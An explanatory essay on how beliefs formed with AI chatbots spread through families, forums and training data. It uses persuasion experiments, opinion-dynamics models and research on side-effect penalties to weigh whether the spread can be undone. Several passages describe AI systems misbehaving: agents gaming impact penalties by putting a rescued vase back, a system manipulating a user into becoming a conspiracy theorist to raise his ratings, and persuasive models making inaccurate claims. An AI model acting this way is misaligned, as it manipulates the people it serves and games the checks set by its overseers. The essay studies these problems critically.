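# How beliefs shaped by AI chatbots spread to other people, and whether the spread can be undone

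## How a belief formed with a chatbot reaches other people

People sometimes change their minds while talking with an AI chatbot, and afterwards they talk with other people. Research on persuasion, on rumour and social networks, and on the text AI systems learn from bears on how the new belief spreads. Whether one strong claim is true depends on how this happens. The claim is that correcting a chatbot's user no longer undoes the effect once the belief has passed to others, and that the effect becomes practically irreversible across a whole population. "Practically irreversible" means that the effect could be undone in principle, but nobody could do it with the information they have and without unacceptable expense or harm.

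In an invented example, a man in his fifties asks a chatbot about his nighttime leg cramps. It recommends a magnesium tablet before bed and gives several reasons. After a few more questions, he is convinced. On Sunday he tells his sister and son-in-law, and a few days later he recommends the tablets on a forum for amateur cyclists. Some months after that, a company building a new language model copies the forum, along with many other web pages, into the model's training text. The example does not depend on whether magnesium relieves cramps.

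A belief formed with a chatbot can spread to other people in three ways. The person who holds it can tell others in conversation, which is private and usually leaves no record. They can also post it online, where strangers can read and copy it for years. Finally, text that an AI wrote or influenced can return to an AI system, which may then pass the belief to new users who have never met that person or visited the forum where they posted.

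The man who had the conversation with the chatbot is the direct user. His sister, his son-in-law and any cyclist who takes up the advice are second-hand recipients. They all hold an AI-shaped belief, which is a belief that a person would not hold, or would hold less strongly, without the chatbot's answer. Such a belief may be true or false.

Suppose the man reads a good article on cramps and returns to his earlier belief. This is individual reversal, and his sister may still go on buying the tablets. Population reversal would mean returning the distribution of beliefs among everyone to what it would have been without the AI's influence. The man can report what he used to think, but nobody can observe a population that never had the chatbot, so researchers can only estimate whether population reversal has happened.

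### How text gets back into an AI system

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection called its pretraining data, much of which comes from the public web. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for instance, learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Developers then adjust the model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it answers questions and holds a conversation.

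Posts on the cyclists' forum can end up in a model's pretraining data. If one does, deleting it later doesn't remove it from the company's copy, and the model keeps whatever it learned until the company retrains or replaces it. But one post among trillions of tokens will seldom change what a model produces. A belief probably gets back into a model this way only if many people post much the same thing, or if little else has been written on the subject.

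In live web search, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input, next to the user's question. The model uses both to write an answer, and its learned parameters don't change. A forum post can reach a new user this way within days, and on an obscure question a single page may supply most of the answer. But this kind of spread is also easier to stop, because later searches will not find a page once it is gone from the web and from the search engine's index.

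### How far a conversation moves people, and for how long

The spread of beliefs from chatbot users to other people matters because conversations with chatbots change what users believe. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people who talked with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 11.76 points closer to the position. The difference was 10.51 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for xAI's Grok-3. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among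 people who had disagreed at the start.

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of checkable factual claims it made in the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This matters for spread because people can repeat factual claims to others, including false ones. In fact-checking, 81% of the claims were rated accurate overall. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue from information, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

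Some participants in these experiments had no conversation and only read a 200-word message that a model had written, which is closer to reading a post. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message alone had roughly two thirds of the conversation's effect. A chatbot's arguments can therefore persuade people who never talked with it, at least when they read the original text. This may not hold when someone retells the arguments from memory.

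A second project, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives a rough idea of how persuasive the retelling might be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since extended, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved attitudes 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised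 it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When the researchers held it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters they had coached between rounds. The man with the cramps is more limited still, since he has only what he remembers. The ordinary people in the experiment, who were offered a small bonus for persuading their partners, moved them by 4.7 points, a little over a third of the AI's effect. A brother may move his sister more than that, because the people in the experiment were strangers to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts.

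People who talk with a chatbot are unlikely to weed out its errors before passing its argument on. In the 2026 study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were.

The effects fade, though. One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The longest earlier follow-ups, including one by Thomas Costello and colleagues on conspiracy beliefs, ended at one or two months. In September 2026 the AISI and Oxford team went back to its participants, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human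 persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received a new donation offer about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

The team did not preregister the follow-up (publicly commit to its design beforehand), and the two projects used different models and issues, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve. But people lost about 86% of a shift within a year, which is evidence against the idea that a conversation fixes a belief permanently. An argument for irreversibility has to rest instead on what the direct user does before the belief fades. A man who believes firmly in magnesium for three weeks can tell others about it during that time, and their belief won't automatically weaken when his does. It may also fade, perhaps sooner than his, but neither study followed anyone except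 the direct users.

The numbers may also overstate or understate the effect in ordinary use. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and the models were instructed to persuade them, while a chatbot that someone consults about cramps has no such instruction. But real users can return to the same subject day after day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

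### When an answer becomes a belief

A ten-point shift on a survey scale falls short of a settled conviction. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), a conceptual paper with no data, tries to describe the further steps. It defines belief offloading as a special case of letting an outside tool do one's mental work, in which the tool forms, keeps or revises a belief for the person. Someone who saves a phone number, by comparison, hands over only the storage of a fact. The paper sets three conditions for belief offloading.

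1. Dependence. The AI system's output is a non-trivial cause of the person's coming to hold the belief. The person may still feel that the conclusion was entirely their own.
2. Action. The person reasons from the belief and does things that presuppose it.
3. Persistence. The person's later reasoning and conduct stay in line with the original output after the conversation is over.

The man meets the dependence condition when the chatbot's answer convinces him, the action condition when he buys the tablets, and the persistence condition if he is still taking them in spring and has stopped wondering why. The paper is not quite consistent about whether he must meet all three. Its formal definition requires all of them, but in the discussion that follows, dependence and action may be enough, and persistence marks the point at which the belief becomes stable. Guingrich and colleagues treat the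 phenomenon as a matter of degree, which makes the inconsistency less serious.

The persuasion experiments provide better evidence for some of these conditions than for others. Random assignment provides good evidence of dependence, because the people who talked with a persuasive model differ from the control group only by chance and by the conversation. The donation test provides some evidence about action, at low stakes. The ten-month follow-up measured persistence and found that little of the effect remained on average. That average, 1.9 points, could come from a small shift in nearly everyone or from a few people who changed their minds for good.

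Persistence may be the least important of the three conditions for spread. A belief needs only dependence to count as AI-shaped, and a person can pass one on in the first week and drop it in the second. Persistence matters more for reversing a belief in an individual, which is complicated because, according to the paper, one offloaded belief can serve as a premise for others. Someone might accept a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable and then form further beliefs by trusting those sources. Correcting the first belief would not by itself remove the rest.

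Guingrich and colleagues use "cascade" for that kind of knock-on effect within a single person's beliefs. They cover effects on other people mainly in a table of hypothetical examples. In one, friends copy the lifestyle advice that someone got from an AI system. In another, a philosophy student repeats arguments that an AI system structured for her, and her peers think the arguments are her own. The researchers leave whether and how this happens to future research. Their open questions include how offloaded beliefs move through social networks and "does AI-mediated belief change spread differently than human-mediated?"

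### How this differs from ordinary rumour

A belief formed with a chatbot might spread differently from a rumour, because a chatbot can start the same belief in thousands of unconnected circles of acquaintances in the same week. A rumour typically starts in one or a few places and passes from person to person. It takes time to move from one circle to the next, and people who hear it early can sometimes say where it came from.

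Chatbots reach a very large number of people. In 2026 OpenAI wrote on its blog that its models "now reach more than one billion active users", as CTV News reported. By September 29 of that year the company put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Google counts a billion people a month for its Gemini app, and Meta gave a figure of more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which collects these figures, rightly warns against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones. All of them count people who used a product for any purpose, even tidying up an email, so they measure reach, not influence. Even so, if only one weekly ChatGPT user in a hundred thousand asked about leg cramps, that would be 12,000 people, and if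 the model tended to recommend magnesium, most of them would be pushed towards it.

The man's sister might then hear about magnesium from her brother and again from a colleague who has never met him. She would reasonably treat this as two independent opinions, even though both came from the same model.

Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users talk to one of a few systems, so an update to a model could also move beliefs in one direction across a whole population. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, and the more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so the persuasion doesn't depend much on tailoring, which might have moved different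 users in different directions.

However, people who use the same model don't necessarily get the same message. Answers vary with the wording of the question, and Guingrich and colleagues themselves argue that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations tends to produce output that fits what the user already thinks. To the extent that this happens, a billion users would each become more settled in their own opinions, and the model would do less to move them all in the same direction. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the subject, since most people have a position to defend on immigration but few have one on leg cramps.

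Television and newspapers also reach millions of people at once, but they do so publicly, so critics can see and answer a claim, and people can usually say where they heard it. The man's conversation with the chatbot was private, and when he tells his sister about magnesium, he may say "I read that" or give no source at all. Without the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from, she would have no reason to think that a correction later published by the chatbot's maker concerned her.

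Naming the chatbot might not have made her more sceptical. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its persuasive effect. But the label would have given her a way to connect any later correction with something she believes.

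## The argument that correcting individual users is not enough

The case for practical irreversibility has five premises.

1. Some conversations with chatbots change what people believe for weeks or longer.
2. Some of these people repeat the belief to others.
3. The second-hand recipients don't know that it came from a chatbot, so a correction sent to the direct user misses them.
4. Some of what people repeat becomes text, which readers and later AI models take for independent evidence.
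5. Nobody records who now holds the belief, or what those people would otherwise have believed.

Premises 1 to 3 support a modest conclusion, that reversing a belief in individual users doesn't reverse it in the population. But once the chatbot's maker had corrected the man with the cramps, he could ring his sister and say he was wrong. The conclusion therefore needs an assumption missing from the premises, that people pass on corrections less often or less convincingly than they passed on the belief.

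Given premise 4, the belief can persist after every direct user has returned to an earlier view, because the man's forum post can go on convincing cyclists. Under premise 5, the maker may have a log of the man's conversation, but it has no record of his Sunday visit to his sister. It therefore can't send a correction to the people who need one, or check afterwards whether the population believes what it would have believed without the chatbot.

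Even together, the five premises do not show that the spread is irreversible in practice, because a correction can be broadcast to everyone without identifying who holds the belief. That conclusion needs a sixth premise, that broadcast corrections are too weak, too expensive or too harmful. Premise 1 also holds only for a limited time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the change in participants' views had disappeared after one month, so a belief of that kind is most likely to spread to other people early.

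### What "irreversible" can mean

An effect may be irreversible because nothing could undo it. It may also be reversible, but only over a long time and at great expense, which for a belief means persuading people again on a large scale. Or people may be unable to tell whether they have reversed it, because they don't know what the world would have looked like without it.

A formula from computer science separates the first two senses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how a software agent (a program that chooses actions to earn a numerical reward) can finish a task without needless damage. When actions have predictable results, they define the reachability of one state of the world from another as γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ set to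 1, reachability is 1 if there is any route and 0 if there is none. With γ at 0.99, reachability is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away and less than 0.01 for one 500 steps away.

A population that has picked up a mistaken belief about magnesium may be far from its earlier state, but it can still return to it. People forget, read something else or stop buying the tablets, and none of the premises rules this out. The argument therefore doesn't show that the spread can't be undone in the first sense, and it shows this in the second sense only with the sixth premise. Krakovna and colleagues point out that their formula counts time and ignores other drawbacks, so it would rate a route back as easy if it took only one step, even a very damaging one. A heavy-handed public campaign might be such a route.

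Premise 5 leads directly to the third sense. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator of its small grid world, so it could always compute what would have happened if it had done nothing. Nobody has a simulator like that for a country. But the same problem applies to television and every other influence that reached everyone before anyone thought to keep a comparison group. An effect may also have gone away by itself even if nobody can verify that it was reversed.

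### Why cancelling an effect can cause new ones

Suppose a developer accepts the argument and trains its model to cancel its own effects on opinion. Adding an opposite effect in this way is called offsetting, and research on side effects gives reasons to expect trouble from it. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward for the task − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

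The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and the baseline is the state that counts as "no impact". Krakovna and colleagues show that the choice of baseline matters a lot.

The simplest baseline for measuring an agent's side effects is the starting state. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so under some penalties an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. Individual reversal, which returns a user to the belief they held before the conversation, has the same flaw if much time has passed. A developer that restored everyone's opinions to those in a survey from before the model's release would also erase whatever people had since learned from their doctors.

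Population reversal uses a different baseline, the world as it would have become if the agent had done nothing. In another test world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to take the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt.

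Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, illustrate this with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for that predicted damage when it opens the door, even if it then closes it, so it has no reason to do so. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that would let the agent close the door but keep it from putting the rescued vase back. They call offsetting "still an unsolved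 problem".

Both faults carry over to beliefs. Suppose a user learns from a chatbot that pain spreading from the chest to the arm calls for an ambulance, and would not have learned it otherwise. A model that earns reward by restoring the world as it would have been without AI has an incentive to talk the user out of that belief. With the stepwise baseline, a model that has given bad advice about magnesium has no incentive to correct it, because each new step starts from a situation that already includes the user's belief in that advice.

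A model could bring average opinion on magnesium back to its old level by making other people unduly hostile to it. The survey average would look right, but two groups would be wrong in opposite directions. Those made hostile would also repeat and post their view, because premises 2 to 5 apply to counter-persuasion as much as to the original persuasion.

Lindner and colleagues describe another difficulty that may well apply to public opinion. When small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything the agent does moves the world far from the baseline. A strong penalty for moving it leads the agent to do nothing, while a weak one may let it do real damage. Under a strong penalty, a chatbot would do best not to answer. Describing the world by group averages instead of individuals might help a little, but it brings back the problem with averages.

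These inferences come from grid worlds containing vases, and none of the three papers models what people believe. A developer can also correct an error without setting a target for where opinion should end up, for example by telling users the truth about magnesium. The work on offsetting therefore counts against automatic cancellation much more than against ordinary correction.

### Whose earlier self decides

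A person persuaded by a chatbot may not want to return to their earlier beliefs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. It describes each person as having a changing "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and how the person evaluates the system's actions depends on that state. The paper defines influence relative to an inaction baseline, meaning that a system influences a person if their states develop differently with it than they would have without it.

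In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever there are at least three steps.

Letting the initial Bob decide fails if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, because the system would then push him back each time he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this sort, and every one either risks influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious rule allows a course of action only if every self the person could become likes it at least as well as inaction, and in Bob's case that leaves only inaction.

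Individual reversal gives priority to what the user would have wanted before the conversation. By spring, the man who takes magnesium may have had a winter without cramps and see no reason to become undecided again. In autumn, he might have wanted to hear about any mistake. Whether his earlier or later view should have authority is a moral question, so data about his beliefs can't settle it. The example of Bob doesn't support premise 1, though, since Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops interacting with him.

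One objection to reversal is that changing people's beliefs back without their consent is itself manipulation. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, a second system used to talk Bob out of his conspiracy theories influences him too. They also acknowledge that their formalism can't directly express a person's preferences about being influenced, and consent depends largely on those preferences.

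The objection is strong against covert reversal, such as a developer quietly adjusting a model to steer users back, but weak against an open correction that states what was wrong and gives the evidence, because people can read it and reject it. People who got the belief from someone else are harder to treat well. The man's sister never agreed to talk with a chatbot, and because nobody knows that she holds the belief, nobody can correct her personally or ask whether she wants help. A public correction can still reach her without deceiving her.

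### Other objections

Many AI-shaped beliefs are true, and people should keep them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence that influence from chatbots can be benign. It compares that influence with the effect of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models, either about policy proposals drawn from a set of 65 used in earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone, and 44% of the people who discussed policy said that their views had changed. Across the proposals, their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

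Agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't make a belief true, and the resemblance was partial. The polls had narrowed the spread of opinion, while opinions moved slightly further apart after the conversations, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots flattering users' existing views may have caused this, but they did not test it. They also measured opinions only immediately before and after the conversation.

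Still, the objection weakens the argument considerably when the beliefs are factual. Correcting a mistake about magnesium requires knowing about magnesium, not what each person would have believed without the chatbot. If the aim is accuracy rather than restoring earlier beliefs, the only part of premise 5 that still applies is that nobody knows who holds the mistaken belief. On questions without an agreed answer, such as how to reform taxes, it matters more that we don't know what people would have believed without the chatbot.

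Another objection is that teachers, parents and newspapers have always shaped beliefs without anyone demanding a way to reverse it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) argues in reply that AI differs in speed and scale. An idea no longer has to pass from person to person if a system can persuade millions directly, and political institutions may be unprepared for such a shock. The paper adds that societies have had thousands of years to develop laws and norms for dealing with human persuaders.

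Their essay presents an argument but no experiment, and later evidence has weakened one of its main expectations. They thought personalised messages could make persuasion far more powerful, but personal information made little difference in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A company that can speak to a billion people without intermediaries can also show them a correction.

Societies do revise their errors, often without knowing who held them. Burtell and Woodside mention *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about the pesticide DDT, which contributed to an eventual ban. Carson didn't need to know who thought DDT was safe, because she made her case to the public, which is new persuasion on a large scale. Experiments have also found that corrections can work. A defender of the argument can reply that someone first has to notice the error, which is harder when it spreads through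 private conversations. Persuaders also can't control the results. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but readers demanded food safety standards instead. Burtell and Woodside write that "ideas have a life of their own", and a correction can likewise have effects its author didn't intend.

### Acting before release

If correction afterwards is unreliable, developers have a reason to act earlier. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. The designers can fix the goal at once, but the equipment stays broken. Similarly, a retrained chatbot gives new users better answers but does not help the man's sister.

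Their remedy is to keep options open. For each of a set of other goals, the agent compares how well it could pursue that goal after an action and after doing nothing, and it is penalized for any difference. The goals can be random, and in a simple test five were enough. Researchers are still developing the method, for instance in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). A chatbot could do something roughly equivalent by naming its sources and saying how sure it is, so that users can find out if it was wrong. If the man had a source to pass on, his sister could look it up, and premise 3 would be less likely to hold.

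Burtell and Woodside consider banning some persuasive systems, requiring AI agents to identify themselves, building truthful AI, and legal remedies, and conclude that none would be completely effective. Truthful AI would do the most to limit false beliefs, because it acts before there are any to spread. Identification helps only as long as people who repeat a claim also say that it came from an AI.

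Hewitt and colleagues propose measuring a model's net influence on opinion, both in an evaluation and through ongoing monitoring. Researchers would randomly assign people to discuss either an issue or an unrelated topic with the model, record their views before and after, and compare the average change on each question with the change seen in a deliberative poll. A large difference would call for further investigation, especially if it benefited the company that made the model. They advise against training models to match the polls, because a model might lead people to the same opinions in a worse way, and might sometimes inform people better than a poll does.

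The control group partly fills the gap described in premise 5 by providing an estimate of what people would have believed without the conversation. It doesn't show what they would have believed in a world without chatbots, which matters because the six models moved opinion in very similar ways. If the man hadn't asked this chatbot about his cramps, another might have told him much the same. The method also depends on recent polls, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All their participants were American.

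A test of this kind covers only direct users. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) warns that monitoring only the original broadcaster misses influence that passes between peers. All the participants in that study were language models, so it can't show how much monitoring would miss among people. To find out, researchers could randomise whole families or workplaces, give the chatbot to some members of each, and survey the others.

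## Mathematical models of spread and correction

We can calculate how much of a belief would survive if the chatbot's maker corrected only the direct user, even without surveying whole families. The answer depends on the rule we assume for how people influence each other. In a family of three, about half of the effect remains under one standard rule and none under another, because the rules differ on whether people stay attached to their initial opinions.

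### Averaging what others think

Under the simplest rule, each person's opinion is a number, and in each round everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the people they listen to, themselves included. The rule is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) trace it further back to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure how much power each member has over a group's opinion.

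Let A be the man with the leg cramps, B his sister and C his son-in-law. Each row shows how one person divides their attention.

| | weight on A | weight on B | weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

All three people start at 0, which represents their original view of magnesium. The chatbot moves A to 1. After one round, A is at 0.6 and the other two are at 0.3; after two, A is at 0.48 and the others are at 0.39. The gap between A and the others shrinks by 70% each round, and all three settle at 3/7, or about 0.43.

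The 3/7 is A's "social power", French's term for the weight of one person's starting opinion in the group's final one. If A's social power is p, B and C share the remaining 1 − p. Each of them gives A a weight of 0.3, so p = 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p). Solving this gives 3/7 for A, which leaves 2/7 each for B and C.

Now suppose the chatbot's maker puts A back to 0 at some point, and the family goes on talking.

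| When A returns to 0 | B and C at that moment | Group settles at | Share of the full shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | – | 0.43 | 100% |
| after one round | 0.30 | 0.17 | 40% |
| after two rounds | 0.39 | 0.22 | 52% |
| after full convergence | 0.43 | 0.24 | 57% |

Most of the damage happens in the first round. The correction doesn't last even for A himself, because his sister and son-in-law pull him back toward the belief. One round later his belief is at 0.12, and it ends up at 0.17, the same as the others'.

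The table shows that correcting the direct user can fail even when people pass on corrections as readily as beliefs. The man's sister gives his corrected belief of 0 as much weight as she gave his earlier belief of 1, yet 40% of the shift remains. To bring the group back to 0 by correcting him after one round, the maker would have to push him to −0.4, since 3/7 × (−0.4) + 4/7 × 0.3 = 0. This would be offsetting, which has the same drawbacks here as elsewhere, and it would leave him more sceptical about magnesium than before he asked.

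Other corrections take less effort, though. One person who keeps repeating the correction can bring the whole family back close to 0. If the man stays at 0 and stops averaging, his sister and son-in-law drop from 0.3 to 0.21 and then to 0.15, and after ten rounds they are below 0.01. If a public correction moves all three people 60% of the way back to 0 after the first round, the family settles at 0.17, the same level as when the maker resets A completely.

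In general, correcting direct users (the people who asked the chatbot themselves) after opinions have fully mixed leaves a share of the shift equal to 1 minus their combined social power. With a single direct user in a group of hundreds, nearly all of the shift remains, though the effect on each person is very small. But if direct users hold 80% of the social power, correcting all of them leaves only 20% of the shift. The more people get a belief directly from the chatbot, the more of the shift its maker can undo by writing to its users. Huge reach therefore doesn't straightforwardly support the claim that the spread is irreversible.

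### Opinions with an anchor

Under the DeGroot rule, a connected group whose members all give their own opinion some weight ends in complete agreement. Real groups often don't. The psychologist Robert Abelson, as Proskurnikov and Tempo recount, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting disagreement out of such models. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer was that people keep coming back to an anchor:

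new opinion = λ × anchor + (1 − λ) × weighted average of current opinions

The number λ measures the person's stubbornness. When λ is 0, the rule is DeGroot's, and when it is 1, the person's opinion stays at the anchor. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes a fixed "innate" opinion from the "expressed" one, which changes as people talk. The anchor is usually the person's initial opinion, but Proskurnikov and Tempo also allow it to come from the media or another outside source.

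*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates the standard result that, if everyone is at least slightly stubborn, the final opinions are a fixed weighted mix of the anchors. The opinions people hold along the way don't affect the outcome, so a chatbot's effect lasts only if the conversation moved an anchor.

If everyone in the same family has λ = 0.2, and the chatbot moves A's opinion to 1 while all the anchors stay at 0, the opinions after one round are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.24. Without any correction, all three are below 0.05 after ten rounds and keep falling.

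If the conversation also moves A's anchor to 1, the shift persists, and A settles at 0.58 and the other two at 0.32. If the maker later returns A's anchor to 0, all three gradually drift back to 0, because the other two anchors never moved.

Correcting A alone does not fully reverse the shift if B and C have made the belief their own. Suppose B and C have held their 0.32 for so long that it has become their anchor before the maker returns A's anchor to 0. A then ends at 0.13 and B and C at 0.22, so about 47% of the original average shift remains. Whether a correction comes in time therefore depends on how quickly hearsay becomes an anchor.

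A chatbot can also have a lasting effect without moving anyone's anchor, if people keep consulting it. If the man asks again every week and gives the answer a weight of 0.2, the chatbot's answer replaces his anchor in the equation, and the family again settles at 0.58 and 0.32. It stays there as long as he keeps asking and the answer stays the same. In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out and Neumann (2025) prove that a single media source is much more powerful if it never adapts its opinion than if it does. A steady correction can limit such a source's influence but not cancel it. In a small example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, a person who gives equal weight to themselves and to two sources that never change ends up exactly halfway between the sources, whatever the person's initial opinion. A doctor who always says 0 and a chatbot that always says 1 would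 therefore leave a patient at 0.5. Correcting the chatbot would help that patient more than finding a second doctor.

If people's anchors moved little, the effect on direct users would fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. DeGroot averaging in a large circle of friends would also produce this fading, because the persuaded person drifts back towards the others while each of them moves slightly towards that person. The effect would then have spread across the group, rather than disappeared as it would with stable anchors. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes by surveying only direct users.

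The Friedkin–Johnsen model has better support as a description of real people, because researchers have tested it in experiments with small and medium-sized groups. Its equations also fit most of the simulated language-model agents in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), but that doesn't show that they fit people. Nobody has tested the model on beliefs that began with a chatbot.

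### Counting believers

Some beliefs are closer to yes or no: the sister buys the tablets or she doesn't. For these a branching model is more natural. Suppose each person who takes up the belief convinces m others on average. One persuaded user leads to m believers at the next step, m² at the step after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the total, counting the user, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

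A correction that reaches only the user therefore reaches a share 1 − m of everyone who took up the belief.

| m | Believers per persuaded user | Share reached by correcting the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% |

So correcting users is never quite enough once they have told others, but it nearly is when m = 0.2. Timing also matters, because a user corrected before telling anyone passes the belief to no one, while one corrected halfway through telling people leaves, on average, half as many believers as they otherwise would have.

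The total is the number of people who ever believed. If each person's belief fades and m is below 1, the number of current believers falls to zero with or without a correction.

Fading also affects m, because m is the rate at which a believer convinces others multiplied by how long they believe. Someone who convinces one person every six weeks and loses interest after three weeks has an m of 0.5. A public correction that makes everyone lose interest sooner lowers m at every step of the chain, while a private message to the direct user lowers it only at the first step.

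When m is above 1, the sum has no limit. Each step adds more believers than the last, until there start to be too few people left who haven't heard the belief. In a large population that mixes at random, the share s who eventually adopt it satisfies s = 1 − e^(−ms), which gives about 58% at m = 1.5. Correcting the original users then does very little to reduce the spread.

A single chain can still die out early by chance. If the number of people each believer convinces follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent chance events), a chain with m = 1.5 has about a 42% chance of dying out. A rumour that starts with one person may well vanish, but if a chatbot starts ten such chains, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 6,000.

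If m is above 1 and people who have dropped the belief can pick it up again, it can also circulate for years even though nobody holds it for longer than a month at a time. Experiments in which persuasion faded therefore don't show that a belief will die out in a population. A correction can stop the spread without reaching everyone. At m = 1.5, the belief starts to decline once more than a third of the people who might hear the claim are no longer open to it, because each believer then convinces fewer than one other person on average. At m = 3, the threshold is two thirds. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for vaccination, but it doesn't account for how hard it is to make people immune to a bad argument, which may be much harder than vaccinating them.

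### When one source is not enough

In the branching model, a person can adopt a belief after hearing it from one acquaintance. Some beliefs instead spread by what sociologists call complex contagion, in which people adopt a belief only after hearing it from several acquaintances. If a woman needs two sources, her brother alone will not persuade her, however often he repeats the claim. Under this rule, a rumour with a single origin spreads poorly outside tight groups, whose members share many acquaintances.

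A chatbot avoids this obstacle because it can persuade her brother and her colleague separately. Suppose everyone has ten acquaintances and the chatbot has convinced 1% of the population, scattered at random. A person then has about a 0.4% chance of having at least two convinced acquaintances. If the chatbot has convinced 10% of the population, the chance is 26%. A tenfold increase in the number of people convinced directly by the chatbot therefore produces about a sixtyfold increase in the number who are ready to adopt the belief from people they know.

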